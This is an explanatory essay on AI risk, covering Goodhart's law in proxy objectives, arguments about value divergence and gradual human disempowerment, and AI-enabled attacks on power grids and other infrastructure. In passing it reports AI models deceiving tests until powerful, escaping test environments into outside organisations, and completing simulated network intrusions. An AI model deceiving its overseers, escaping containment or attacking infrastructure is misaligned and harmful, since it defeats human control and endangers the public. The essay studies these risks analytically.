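Even without scarcity, two objectives that score most plans similarly can disagree sharply about extreme ones. Suppose one plan in a million scores 10 under Norland's objective and −100 under Sudland's. Such a plan might raise average health by abandoning everyone with a rare disease. Adding these plans to the model lowers the correlation between the two objectives only from 0.90 to 0.89. A system that searches ten plans will almost never find one, but a system that searches a million has a 63% chance of finding at least one. If it does, it will choose that plan because nothing else scores nearly as high under Norland's objective. Sudland's expected score from the million-plan search therefore drops from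 4.38 to about −62.

Testing would probably not reveal the problem in advance. An inspector who examined 1,000 random plans would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing a disastrous one, and would otherwise report that the two objectives agreed very well. Good agreement between today's systems on everyday questions would therefore be weak evidence of what much stronger systems might do with options that nobody has considered yet.

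Mathematicians study this problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They treat the score a system maximises as the true goal plus a discrepancy, and ask what happens as optimisation gets stronger. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the answer depends on how common extreme discrepancies are. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, the correlation between score and goal fades very slowly. If it has heavy tails, meaning extreme values are much more common, the correlation can turn negative. The paper also constructs a case in which maximising the score does unlimited harm to the goal, even though the discrepancy averages zero and has a small, fixed variance.

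*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Heavy tails are not the only factor. In an example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), large discrepancies tend to occur where the true goal is poorly served, and this also affects how quickly the goal suffers. The rare plans in the Norland example share this feature, because Norland's score is highest where Sudland's is lowest.

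It is unclear whether real moral disagreements look more like the bell curve or the rare disaster. Alexander's examples point to the disaster. He suggests that utilitarianism, taken to its limit, would fill the universe with rats on heroin, which many religious believers would rank among the worst outcomes. But these are thought experiments about pure theories, and few people follow one theory to its limit. Carlsmith says the general argument is not conclusive and that its defenders need to explain when and why the correlation fails.

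### The argument from variance in human values

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* comes closest to stating the whole case in one place. "X-risk" is short for existential risk. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People who broadly agree about good outcomes today might, with much more power, want outcomes that the others would consider catastrophic.
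2. AI may give some people or groups the power to bring about the futures they want.
3. The result may therefore be catastrophic by the values of most other people.

The page's example is a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. With enough power, the utilitarian might replace humans with efficient systems for producing pleasure, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would consider the other's future a terrible loss.

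The argument is about the people whom AI makes powerful, and deployers' instructions and regulation are not part of it. Because it rests on the assumption that the AI serves those people well, solving the technical problem that worries MIRI would not remove this danger, and could increase it by making AI a more dependable tool for whoever controlled it.

Hendrycks (2026) raises a similar worry in *Suicidal Compassion*, arguing that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. But such beliefs would become a system's values only if their holders got them past colleagues and into the model's training, or controlled the system themselves.

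AI Impacts offers the counterargument that people might largely agree about good outcomes if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith doubts this and calls it a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. He still thinks many people would use great power far better than an AI with a worthless goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips.

The second premise also requires AI to strengthen some groups more than others, because if it strengthens everyone about equally, no group can impose its ideal future on the rest. Carlsmith suggests that the underlying problem may be the balance of power more than anyone's values. People with incompatible ideals can live together now partly because checks on power prevent any of them from ruling as dictators.

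Readers of Carlsmith's essay debated this idea in a comment thread, *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*. One objected that if adding powerful beings with different values to the world were dangerous, population growth would be too, yet people are probably no worse off sharing the Earth with eight billion others than with 800 million. Another replied that people in ordinary life share many concerns, since almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and most care about one another to some extent. The danger in Carlsmith's scenario comes from one person gaining the power to rearrange everything.

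Both comments suggest that variety alone would not cause a catastrophe. Naam (2026) goes further in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, treating a wide spread of AI as protection against concentrated power. But a balance of power among AI systems would do little for people if none of the systems cared about them. Carlsmith compares this to a world of rival office-supply maximisers, some wanting staples and others thumbtacks.

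### A shared core of prohibitions

Systems could also differ on many questions even if they all refuse to do certain things. Korinek and Balwit describe society's preferences as a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others open. For example, nearly everyone may prefer A to both B and C but disagree about whether B is better than C. They define an AI system as socially aligned if it never contradicts the rankings that society agrees on. Two systems could meet this standard and still choose differently between B and C.

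Korinek and Balwit expect agreement to shrink as a group grows, but they think all of humanity would still agree on some things, such as wanting to avoid human extinction. Bostrom and his co-authors point to international law, which absolutely prohibits slavery, torture and genocide. People can support such rules without sharing a moral theory. One person may oppose torture because they believe human life is sacred, and another because torture causes suffering. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

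Unlike an objective, a prohibition removes options before the system compares them. If both countries forbade plans that abandon the sick, Norland's system would discard the one-in-a-million plans, and Sudland's expected score would return to 4.38. Norland could keep its preference for total years of healthy life. This is a strong answer to the claim that different instructions must end in catastrophe, because the countries need to agree only about the worst outcomes, which are the easiest to agree on.

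Agreement on human rights would still leave room for systems to diverge. A ban on torture does not determine who should receive scarce energy or computer chips, and rights to goods such as healthcare have less international support than rights against violence. Countries can also adopt the same rule but interpret it differently. Norland and Sudland might both forbid their systems to kill patients, yet disagree about whether withdrawing an expensive treatment counts as killing.

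New abilities can also create harms that no existing rule covers. Korinek and Balwit give surveillance as an example. When watching people took a lot of labour, the cost alone protected most citizens, and a law against mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI made surveillance cheap, so societies needed new rules. A superintelligent system could find many such gaps at once. A shared list of prohibitions would then protect people only if someone kept extending it, or if the systems understood its purpose well enough to apply it to unforeseen cases.

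## Two rival accounts: gradual dependence and ordinary technology

The arguments so far place the danger inside AI systems, in unintended goals or conflicting instructions. Other researchers look first at the companies, governments and services that use AI, and two groups of them reject the idea of a sudden attack for opposite reasons. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose control of its affairs without any attack, through a long series of ordinary decisions to let machines do more. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control even of very advanced AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, whose effects unfold over decades.

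### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions cannot run without people, a dependence that is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. A café sells coffee because customers have money, and customers have money mainly because employers need their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received around 60% of national output for over a century.

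AI could weaken it by doing people's work. Earlier machines took over single tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to harder ones. Machines that could do nearly all mental work would leave people with little to move on to. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push managers into handing decisions to AI, even reluctantly. Students and employers would also stop investing in skills they expected machines to acquire, which would make the machines harder to do without.

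In the milder version of this future, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but they decide less and less. In the harsher one, people eventually struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Owning shares might not protect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution.

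Culture depends on people in a similar way. A harmful ideology needs living followers, so one that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read, an idea could spread simply because machines reproduced it easily. A possible early case, which has done little harm, is "Sydney", the volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data for later models, and a model from another company now adopts the persona after a few lines of prompting.

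### A state that lives on AI profits

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. That need gave even self-interested rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. States funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues fear that taxes on AI profits would have the same effect.

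In an invented country, the government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and spending. A training programme costs $5 billion and raises wages and spending by 10%. This brings in $8 billion of extra tax, so even a selfish government would pay for it. AI then takes over most jobs. Revenue doubles to $200 billion, but people now contribute only $20 billion of it, and AI companies pay the other $180 billion. The same programme now brings in only $2 billion, $3 billion less than it costs, whereas a 10% rise in AI profits would bring in $18 billion. The government can easily afford the programme, but it no longer has a financial reason to run it.

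Citizens lose bargaining power too. A general strike that halved wages and spending for a year would have cost the government 40% of its revenue before the change, but would cost it 5% afterwards.

A government might respond to unemployment by sharing out the profits from AI. This would solve the immediate income problem, but people would then depend on the state for their living while the state hardly depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because citizens would have to rely on politics for what the labour market used to provide.

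Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. *The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026) describes how Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor, interrupted a Russian news broadcast in March 2022 with a sign telling viewers not to believe propaganda. If the channel had been staffed only by obedient machines, no employee would have been there to protest.

Democracy may be sturdier than this suggests. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that if AI caused most voters economic pain, an elected government would have to respond. Oil wealth does not always weaken democracy either. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, though it was already a democracy and kept taxing its citizens. The invented treasury example leaves out votes, but a government that expects to lose the next election has a strong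 reason to fund the training programme. Barak's argument holds only while elections still work, and he worries that they may not. He describes AI officials who would never leak, blow the whistle or resign when a government told them to pursue its opponents.

### How one loss could speed up the others

People usually expect institutions to restrain one another. Governments regulate companies, voters direct governments, and public debate shapes what voters want. But institutions can also influence those meant to restrain them. For decades the tobacco industry used its profits to shape the law and public attitudes. An AI company could likewise spend its profits on lobbying against limits on automation, and so gain more money for lobbying.

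None of this requires a superintelligence or a hostile plan. Each system could do exactly what its operator asked while people as a whole lost influence, so solving the technical problem of alignment would not be enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human power. This combination needs defending, because a gradual loss gives people time to vote, strike or pass laws, any of which could interrupt the progress. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a country which gave up the economic benefits of AI would fall behind countries that did not. They therefore regard national limits mostly as stopgaps and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

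### From invention to widespread use

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI will transform society but think it will do so slowly. They distinguish between inventing a method, such as the large language model, and building products with it. People and firms must then decide to use the products, and whole industries may have to reorganise before the benefits appear. Higher benchmark scores show progress in methods, but separate factors limit how fast each later stage can proceed.

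Electricity is the main precedent for the ordinary technology account. Its effect on productivity was hard to see for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. Generative AI seemed to spread much faster, but although 40% of American adults were using it by August 2024, most used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

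Progress is slowest where mistakes can kill. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which was an excellent clue in old records but useless for a patient nobody had yet diagnosed.

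Experience of this kind makes hospitals and regulators cautious. Learning is also slower in the physical world. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could move them to harder roads only after they had proved safe on easier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution wherever AI could do serious harm, but their analysis excludes military AI, one of the areas where governments may feel most pressure to hurry.

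### Why greater ability might not bring power

MIRI expects a sufficiently intelligent system to find some way to overpower people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, comes mostly from knowledge and tools. Modern people have nearly the same bodies and brains as their prehistoric ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. AI adds to those tools, so the fair comparison is between AI alone and people with AI.

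In chess, a human partner adds almost nothing to a computer, because the game rewards fast calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks resemble chess. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Some jobs, such as running a nuclear reactor, do need superhuman speed, but engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole job.

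Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can let AI become more capable while limiting what it can access. Operators can give each program only the permissions its task requires, install automatic shut-offs and use simpler systems to monitor more capable ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, people would stop using it long before they let it run a factory. MIRI replies that a clever system would behave well in every test until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to help catch it.

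"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk and compares it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already set, and further measurements settled whether it would hit. Research might similarly show that the risk of an AI takeover is zero. The comparison is fair, but it gives no reason to assume the answer will be reassuring before the research is finished.

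### Resilience instead of prevention

Governments could try to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands by licensing developers, restricting chip exports or banning downloadable models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation and think it would fail, because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. The policy could also create new weaknesses. If thousands of services relied on the same few models, one flaw could expose them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s.

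They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from any shock, whatever its cause. For example, a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a salesperson or a thief, so restrictions on the model will either block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters and safer web browsers work against fraudulent emails whether a human or an AI wrote them.

Hardening a hospital's computers would help against both criminals and an AI system acting on its own, but it would not stop a gradual loss of human influence. Other measures could reduce one danger while making another worse. Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide access to AI, including open models, but acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. MIRI would consider that risk unacceptable.

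### Their response to the events of 2026

The two researchers have kept their main thesis but refined it on security. In May, they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of jobs but not of danger, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They wrote that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology, and that schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defences "will be at real risk". They still expected AI to help defenders, as earlier tools for finding software flaws had, but only if governments paid for the work, and they had little confidence that the US government would.

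Google announced in May that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) criticised the company for keeping the code and logs private and pointed out that the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines. But they accepted that the project added to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

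The possibility that AI will improve itself has become more prominent in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Their 2025 guide to the thesis, in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, maintained that even self-improving AI would face outside limits, but conceded in a footnote that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened. By July 2026 the main claim had become conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless/until there's a discontinuity", but added that he was not very worried about self-improvement. An August essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* reported, based on two case studies, that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, though developers have released stronger models since then.

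The escapes from test environments in 2026 support parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and weaken others. They had argued that a system must prove itself in minor roles before anyone gives it access to important ones. Nobody gave OpenAI's models access to Hugging Face's database, so that safeguard did not apply. Yet Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself, which is the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Model restrictions hindered its staff's investigation, which supports the warning that limits on AI can hamper defenders. The case for resilience is weaker for the two organisations that Anthropic's models entered unnoticed, because this defence depends on the security of each potential victim.

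### Whether the spread of AI agents refutes slow adoption

Programmers have taken up AI agents very quickly, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that adoption takes decades. Newport, in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, surveyed more than 300 software developers last winter and found that most had moved from writing code themselves to instructing agents. He called the speed of the change "stunning".

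Narayanan and Kapoor responded in June with an essay, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) summarises. They divide a programmer's work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it to people who rely on it. Agents have sped up the building, but the other two parts remain hard to automate even as models improve. Employment figures are consistent with this so far. Willison (2026), a programmer who discussed the essay, wrote that the data did not show AI causing mass unemployment. Thompson had noted in May that American unemployment was below 5% and that jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI were growing.

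Software is also an unusually easy case. It has few regulatory barriers, and a programmer can often test a change and undo it. Its rapid adoption of agents is therefore weak evidence of when a grid operator will let AI open and close circuits. Reliability remains a separate obstacle. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a February paper that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten may be a great help to a programmer who checks its work but useless for controlling a dam.

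But software runs nearly everything else. An electricity company that never buys an AI product may still install updates that AI agents wrote, so AI's mistakes could reach the company before its managers decide to adopt AI. The evidence from 2026 weakens the claim that adoption is slow in office work, but barely affects that claim for direct control of dangerous machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that slow adoption doesn't protect against attackers.

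*AI is not normal technology* objects more broadly that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. Early electricity and early superintelligence could produce similar employment figures. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that an impressive new model should not make anyone doubt their thesis, because the thesis concerns AI's effects and not its abilities. Their position therefore has to be judged by how fast organisations hand over important work to AI, which they name as something to track.

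### What gradual dependence predicts

Kulveit and colleagues propose several things to measure. If they are right, workers' share of the economy should eventually fall well below its usual 60%, AI systems should make more major company decisions and spend more money without supervision, and laws should become harder for people to understand. They quote another researcher, Andrew Critch, who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI, most likely in the 2030s, and die out as a result.

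Healthy job figures in 2026 fit both gradual dependence and ordinary technology. In the simplified model behind the gradual dependence account, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all. This makes the account hard to test early. A fall in workers' share of income would not prove it either, since ordinary automation or weaker trade unions could have the same effect.

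Political outcomes would test the two accounts more sharply. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that rely less on citizens' taxes to respond less to citizens' wishes, even if elections continue. Suppose workers' share of income fell by half in several democracies, but voters won generous payments and kept them for decades. The theory would then be right about the economy but wrong about politics. If governments instead began cutting the payments and voters could not remove those governments, Barak's confidence in democracy would look misplaced.

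### The points in dispute

The accounts disagree on matters of fact that evidence could help to settle:

1. **Whether great ability brings overwhelming power.** MIRI thinks a superintelligent system could defeat people even if they had weaker AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor think people with AI tools could keep control.
2. **Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.** Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise the attackers' advantage over essential services. Narayanan, Kapoor and Barak expect defenders to gain more in the long run, provided someone equips them.
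3. **How soon people will hand over important decisions.** Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades in dangerous fields. Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to force the pace.
4. **Whether organisations that keep people in charge will lose to those that don't.** Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor think poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and point out that the cautious driverless-car company Waymo has outlasted more aggressive rivals.
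5. **Whether institutions contain one another's failures or pass them on.** Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in the economy, politics and culture to feed each other, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect audits, regulation and backup systems to stop most failures from spreading.
6. **How much the values of individual systems matter.** They are central for MIRI and for anyone who fears that differently instructed systems will diverge. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if every system were obedient, and Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in limits outside the system than in the values inside it.

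## Whether AI could cause long failures of power and other essential services

Electricity grids are a good test of whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, because hackers have cut power before and investigators have reconstructed what happened. People planned and directed those attacks, often over many months, and the longest blackout lasted about six hours. AI models can now do much of this work faster and more cheaply. Hinton's forecast of a massive brownout by the end of 2027 depends on whether the models can also overcome the obstacles that kept earlier outages short.

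### From an office network to a power cut

An electricity company's office computers handle email, payroll and bills, while its operational technology controls physical equipment such as substations, pumps and turbines. An intruder who takes over the office computers can steal records and stop bills going out, but the power stays on. To cut off customers' power, the intruder must get into the control network, understand the equipment there and send it commands that it will execute.

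The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, explains how this equipment works at a wind or solar farm. The farm feeds its electricity into a small unstaffed substation, where a transformer raises the voltage to 110,000 volts. A remote terminal unit lets the grid operator monitor and control the substation remotely. Separate protection relays detect faults and isolate them. Polish grid operators usually require the farm's messages to pass through a simple serial connection, which makes it harder for an attacker who has taken over the substation to reach the operator's network.

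If a wind farm's remote terminal unit fails, the control room loses contact with the farm, but the turbines keep turning. Substations vary in age and manufacturer, so an attack that works at one may fail at another. Engineers can also drive to a substation and switch the power back on by hand, if the company still employs people who know how.

Restoring power to a whole region normally takes hours or days. Engineers first bring up power stations that can start without outside electricity, then reconnect customers in blocks, matching supply to demand at each step. An outage of weeks or months is likely only if equipment has broken, especially the large transformers that manufacturers build to order.

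### What past attacks achieved

The first cyberattack known to have caused a blackout hit three regional electricity companies in Ukraine in December 2015. The intruders had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. They operated the controls themselves, and staff at one company watched the cursor move across a screen on its own. Crews soon restored power by hand, but it took months to restore all the control rooms' automatic functions.

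A year later, attackers targeted a single large substation near Kyiv with software that sent the commands automatically. Later technical analysis suggested that they had also tried and failed to cause lasting damage to equipment. Another Ukrainian outage, in October 2022, coincided with Russian missile strikes, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

The attack on Poland came on 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers wrecked remote-control equipment, some of which still had its factory passwords. CERT Polska concluded that they had enough access to interrupt generation as well, but that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped at once. At a large plant that produces heat and electricity, suspicious activity had begun in March. The plant's security software blocked the attackers' data-destroying program when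 they ran it.

The attackers got further at a smaller plant, where they shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) made this attack public in August. Investigators took more than three months to work out how the attackers had done it, and found that they had used a weakness common at other Polish organisations and probably abroad.

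| Attack | What was affected or at risk | Length of outage | How service returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Ukrainian companies, 2015 | About 225,000 customers | One to six hours | Crews switched substations back on by hand |
| Kyiv, 2016 | About a fifth of the city's electricity use | A little over an hour | Engineers switched the substation back on by hand |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | At least 30 sites | None, though operators lost remote control | Generation never stopped |
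| Large Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | Heat for nearly half a million customers | None | Security software blocked the attack |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | Heat for 50,000 residents | A brief loss of generation, with no loss of heat | Plant operators responded quickly |

Some accounts make the Polish attack sound closer to a catastrophe than the technical findings suggest. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that 500,000 people could have lost electricity in winter. The technical findings give little support for a blackout of that size, although British officials may have had other intelligence. CERT Polska gives a similar figure, but for people who receive heat from the large plant.

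Investigators also disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Centre 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service, and the UK and EU later blamed the centre too. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

These cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and a state might save its best methods for a war. Still, skilled teams with months to prepare have found it much easier to get into energy companies than to keep the power off.

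An attack on office computers can stop a service for longer. In May 2021, ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) infected the business systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and it stayed closed for about five days. Attacks on the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets in October 2026 showed that food supplies are vulnerable too.

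### What AI models can do in tests

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but held it back from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The ability to exploit flaws may matter more for infrastructure, because operators often leave known flaws unrepaired for years.

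The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company's network, and taking it over requires 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

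A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed it in April. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the range's ordinary computers. Within weeks, a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

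If failed attempts have no consequences, a 30% success rate gives an attacker an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. A real company might notice the first attempt and lock the intruder out. AISI's two cyber ranges were small and had no defenders, and the model lost no marks for setting off alarms. It also began with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

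AISI also measures progress by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, where length is the estimated time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, though each would take an expert at least eight hours, so the test could no longer measure its limit.

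Stronger defences have not stopped the newest models either. Two models solved AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, in which AISI had planted no flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Adkins reports in fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* that one model broke into the hardened network on every run. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, responded on 1 December 2026 by advising organisations that any analysis of their cyber risk from before 2026 was probably out of date.

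The Zero Energy result largely removes the objection that AI can beat only badly protected networks, but it is weaker evidence about blackouts. To cause a long blackout, a model would have to control equipment at many sites and then keep engineers from switching it back on, and breaking into a test network requires neither.

### AI in real attacks

Attackers already use AI against real organisations. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) describes an attacker who used two commercial AI products against nine Mexican government agencies and compromised about 400 million records. It also describes a Chinese-speaking group that sent teams of AI agents against about 50 organisations, some of which ran critical infrastructure. In a month, the agents found more than a dozen previously unknown flaws in network equipment. In Lee's account, neither case interrupted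 an essential service.

For much of 2026, AI seemed to be changing defence more than attack. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to the NCSC, the attackers were using AI to exploit familiar weaknesses faster, more cheaply and more persistently.

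In its annual review, published in November, the NCSC forecasts that attackers are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. In British intelligence assessments, that phrase normally means a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, adds that the agency considers China the state best placed to use AI against infrastructure. But the forecast is of an attempted attack, which could fail or lock only a company's office files.

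The NCSC expects AI to change the number of attacks more than their nature. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it judges that AI is unlikely to alter what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. In RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that his staff dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that states were behind about three-quarters of them.

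### When operators give control to AI

AI could also cause an outage without an attacker if an operator let it control equipment and it made a mistake. Ordinary software has already contributed to a worse blackout than any hacker has caused. In August 2003, a software fault silently stopped the alarms at an Ohio electricity company, so its staff did not realise that power lines were failing. The failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power, some for several days. The Iberian blackout of 2025 was also very large and had no known attacker, but engineers restored almost all supplies within a day.

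AI failures can be harder to fix than those of other software, because nobody writes down the rules that a trained system follows. Suppose a water company uses AI to lower the pressure in its pipes at night and save electricity. The system works for two years, then responds wrongly to an unusual holiday weekend and leaves a hospital without water. Engineers may find no faulty line of code to correct, and 40 other companies may be using the same model.

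PauseAI UK (2026), a campaign group, raised this problem in evidence to Parliament on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Under the bill's reporting rules, a company would classify the hospital incident by its size and duration. Other companies might therefore never learn that an AI system had failed in a new way. PauseAI UK wanted companies to report AI's role and AISI to receive the technical details within 72 hours.

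The group was most concerned that the bill did not require operators to be able to switch off their AI systems or work without them. This is also a practical problem for Sobel's kill switch. If the water company had dismissed the staff who once set the pressure by hand, a minister who ordered the AI off would cause the outage the order was meant to prevent. The company might then keep a faulty or hijacked system running because switching it off looked worse.

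Cyber agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and several other countries took a similar view in December 2025, when they issued voluntary joint principles for AI in operational technology. They advised operators to keep people involved in decisions, to plan for the AI's failure and not to rely on language models for safety decisions.

There are few firm figures on how widely critical infrastructure uses AI. In a 2025 assessment, the NCSC said this use was growing and judged that it would almost certainly give attackers more to exploit. In most of the familiar uses, AI gives advice, such as predicting demand or spotting a worn turbine bearing, while people and older automatic systems still switch the power. A mistaken forecast can waste money, but an engineer can usually overrule it. The danger will grow as companies let AI act on its own forecasts and stop training people to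 do the job without it.

### Faster attacks and faster repairs

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. In August 2026, OpenAI released a version of its model for approved security staff, and that version found previously unknown flaws in the engine behind Google's Chrome browser, which Google then fixed. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, but it was a short one because GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview within a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

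Models that anyone can download are also catching up in hacking ability. In 2025 they trailed the leading models by six to ten months, and AISI has since measured a smaller gap, though its comparison predates Mythos Preview. Once a criminal has downloaded a model, its developer can't cut off access as it could with a hosted one, so infrastructure operators may have only months to prepare for criminals with the abilities of today's restricted models.

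An electricity company may have to visit each substation and interrupt service to update the controller, whereas Google can update most copies of Chrome within days. Some of the Polish controllers had a free feature for rejecting tampered software, but none of the sites had turned it on. AI can find such oversights in minutes, but a company still needs staff, money and permission to correct them.

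Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. One reason is that defenders' mistakes do them more harm. An attacker whose agent crashes a server can try another target, but if a power company's defensive agent wrongly disconnects a healthy substation, the company blacks out its own customers. Narayanan, Kapoor and Barak expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run. That is plausible for browsers and cloud services, which companies can repair centrally, but old industrial equipment will probably remain exposed for years.

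Repair after an attack also depends on trained crews and spare parts, which AI cannot copy. Suppose an attack switches off substations without damaging them, and a company has 30 crews that each need four hours to reach a site, check it and reconnect it. The crews could restore 30 substations in four hours, but 600 would take them 80 hours, or more than three days. AI could plan the crews' routes and identify faults, but it could not supply hundreds of trained engineers overnight. If some sites also needed new controllers and the company had few spares, the last customers might wait for weeks.

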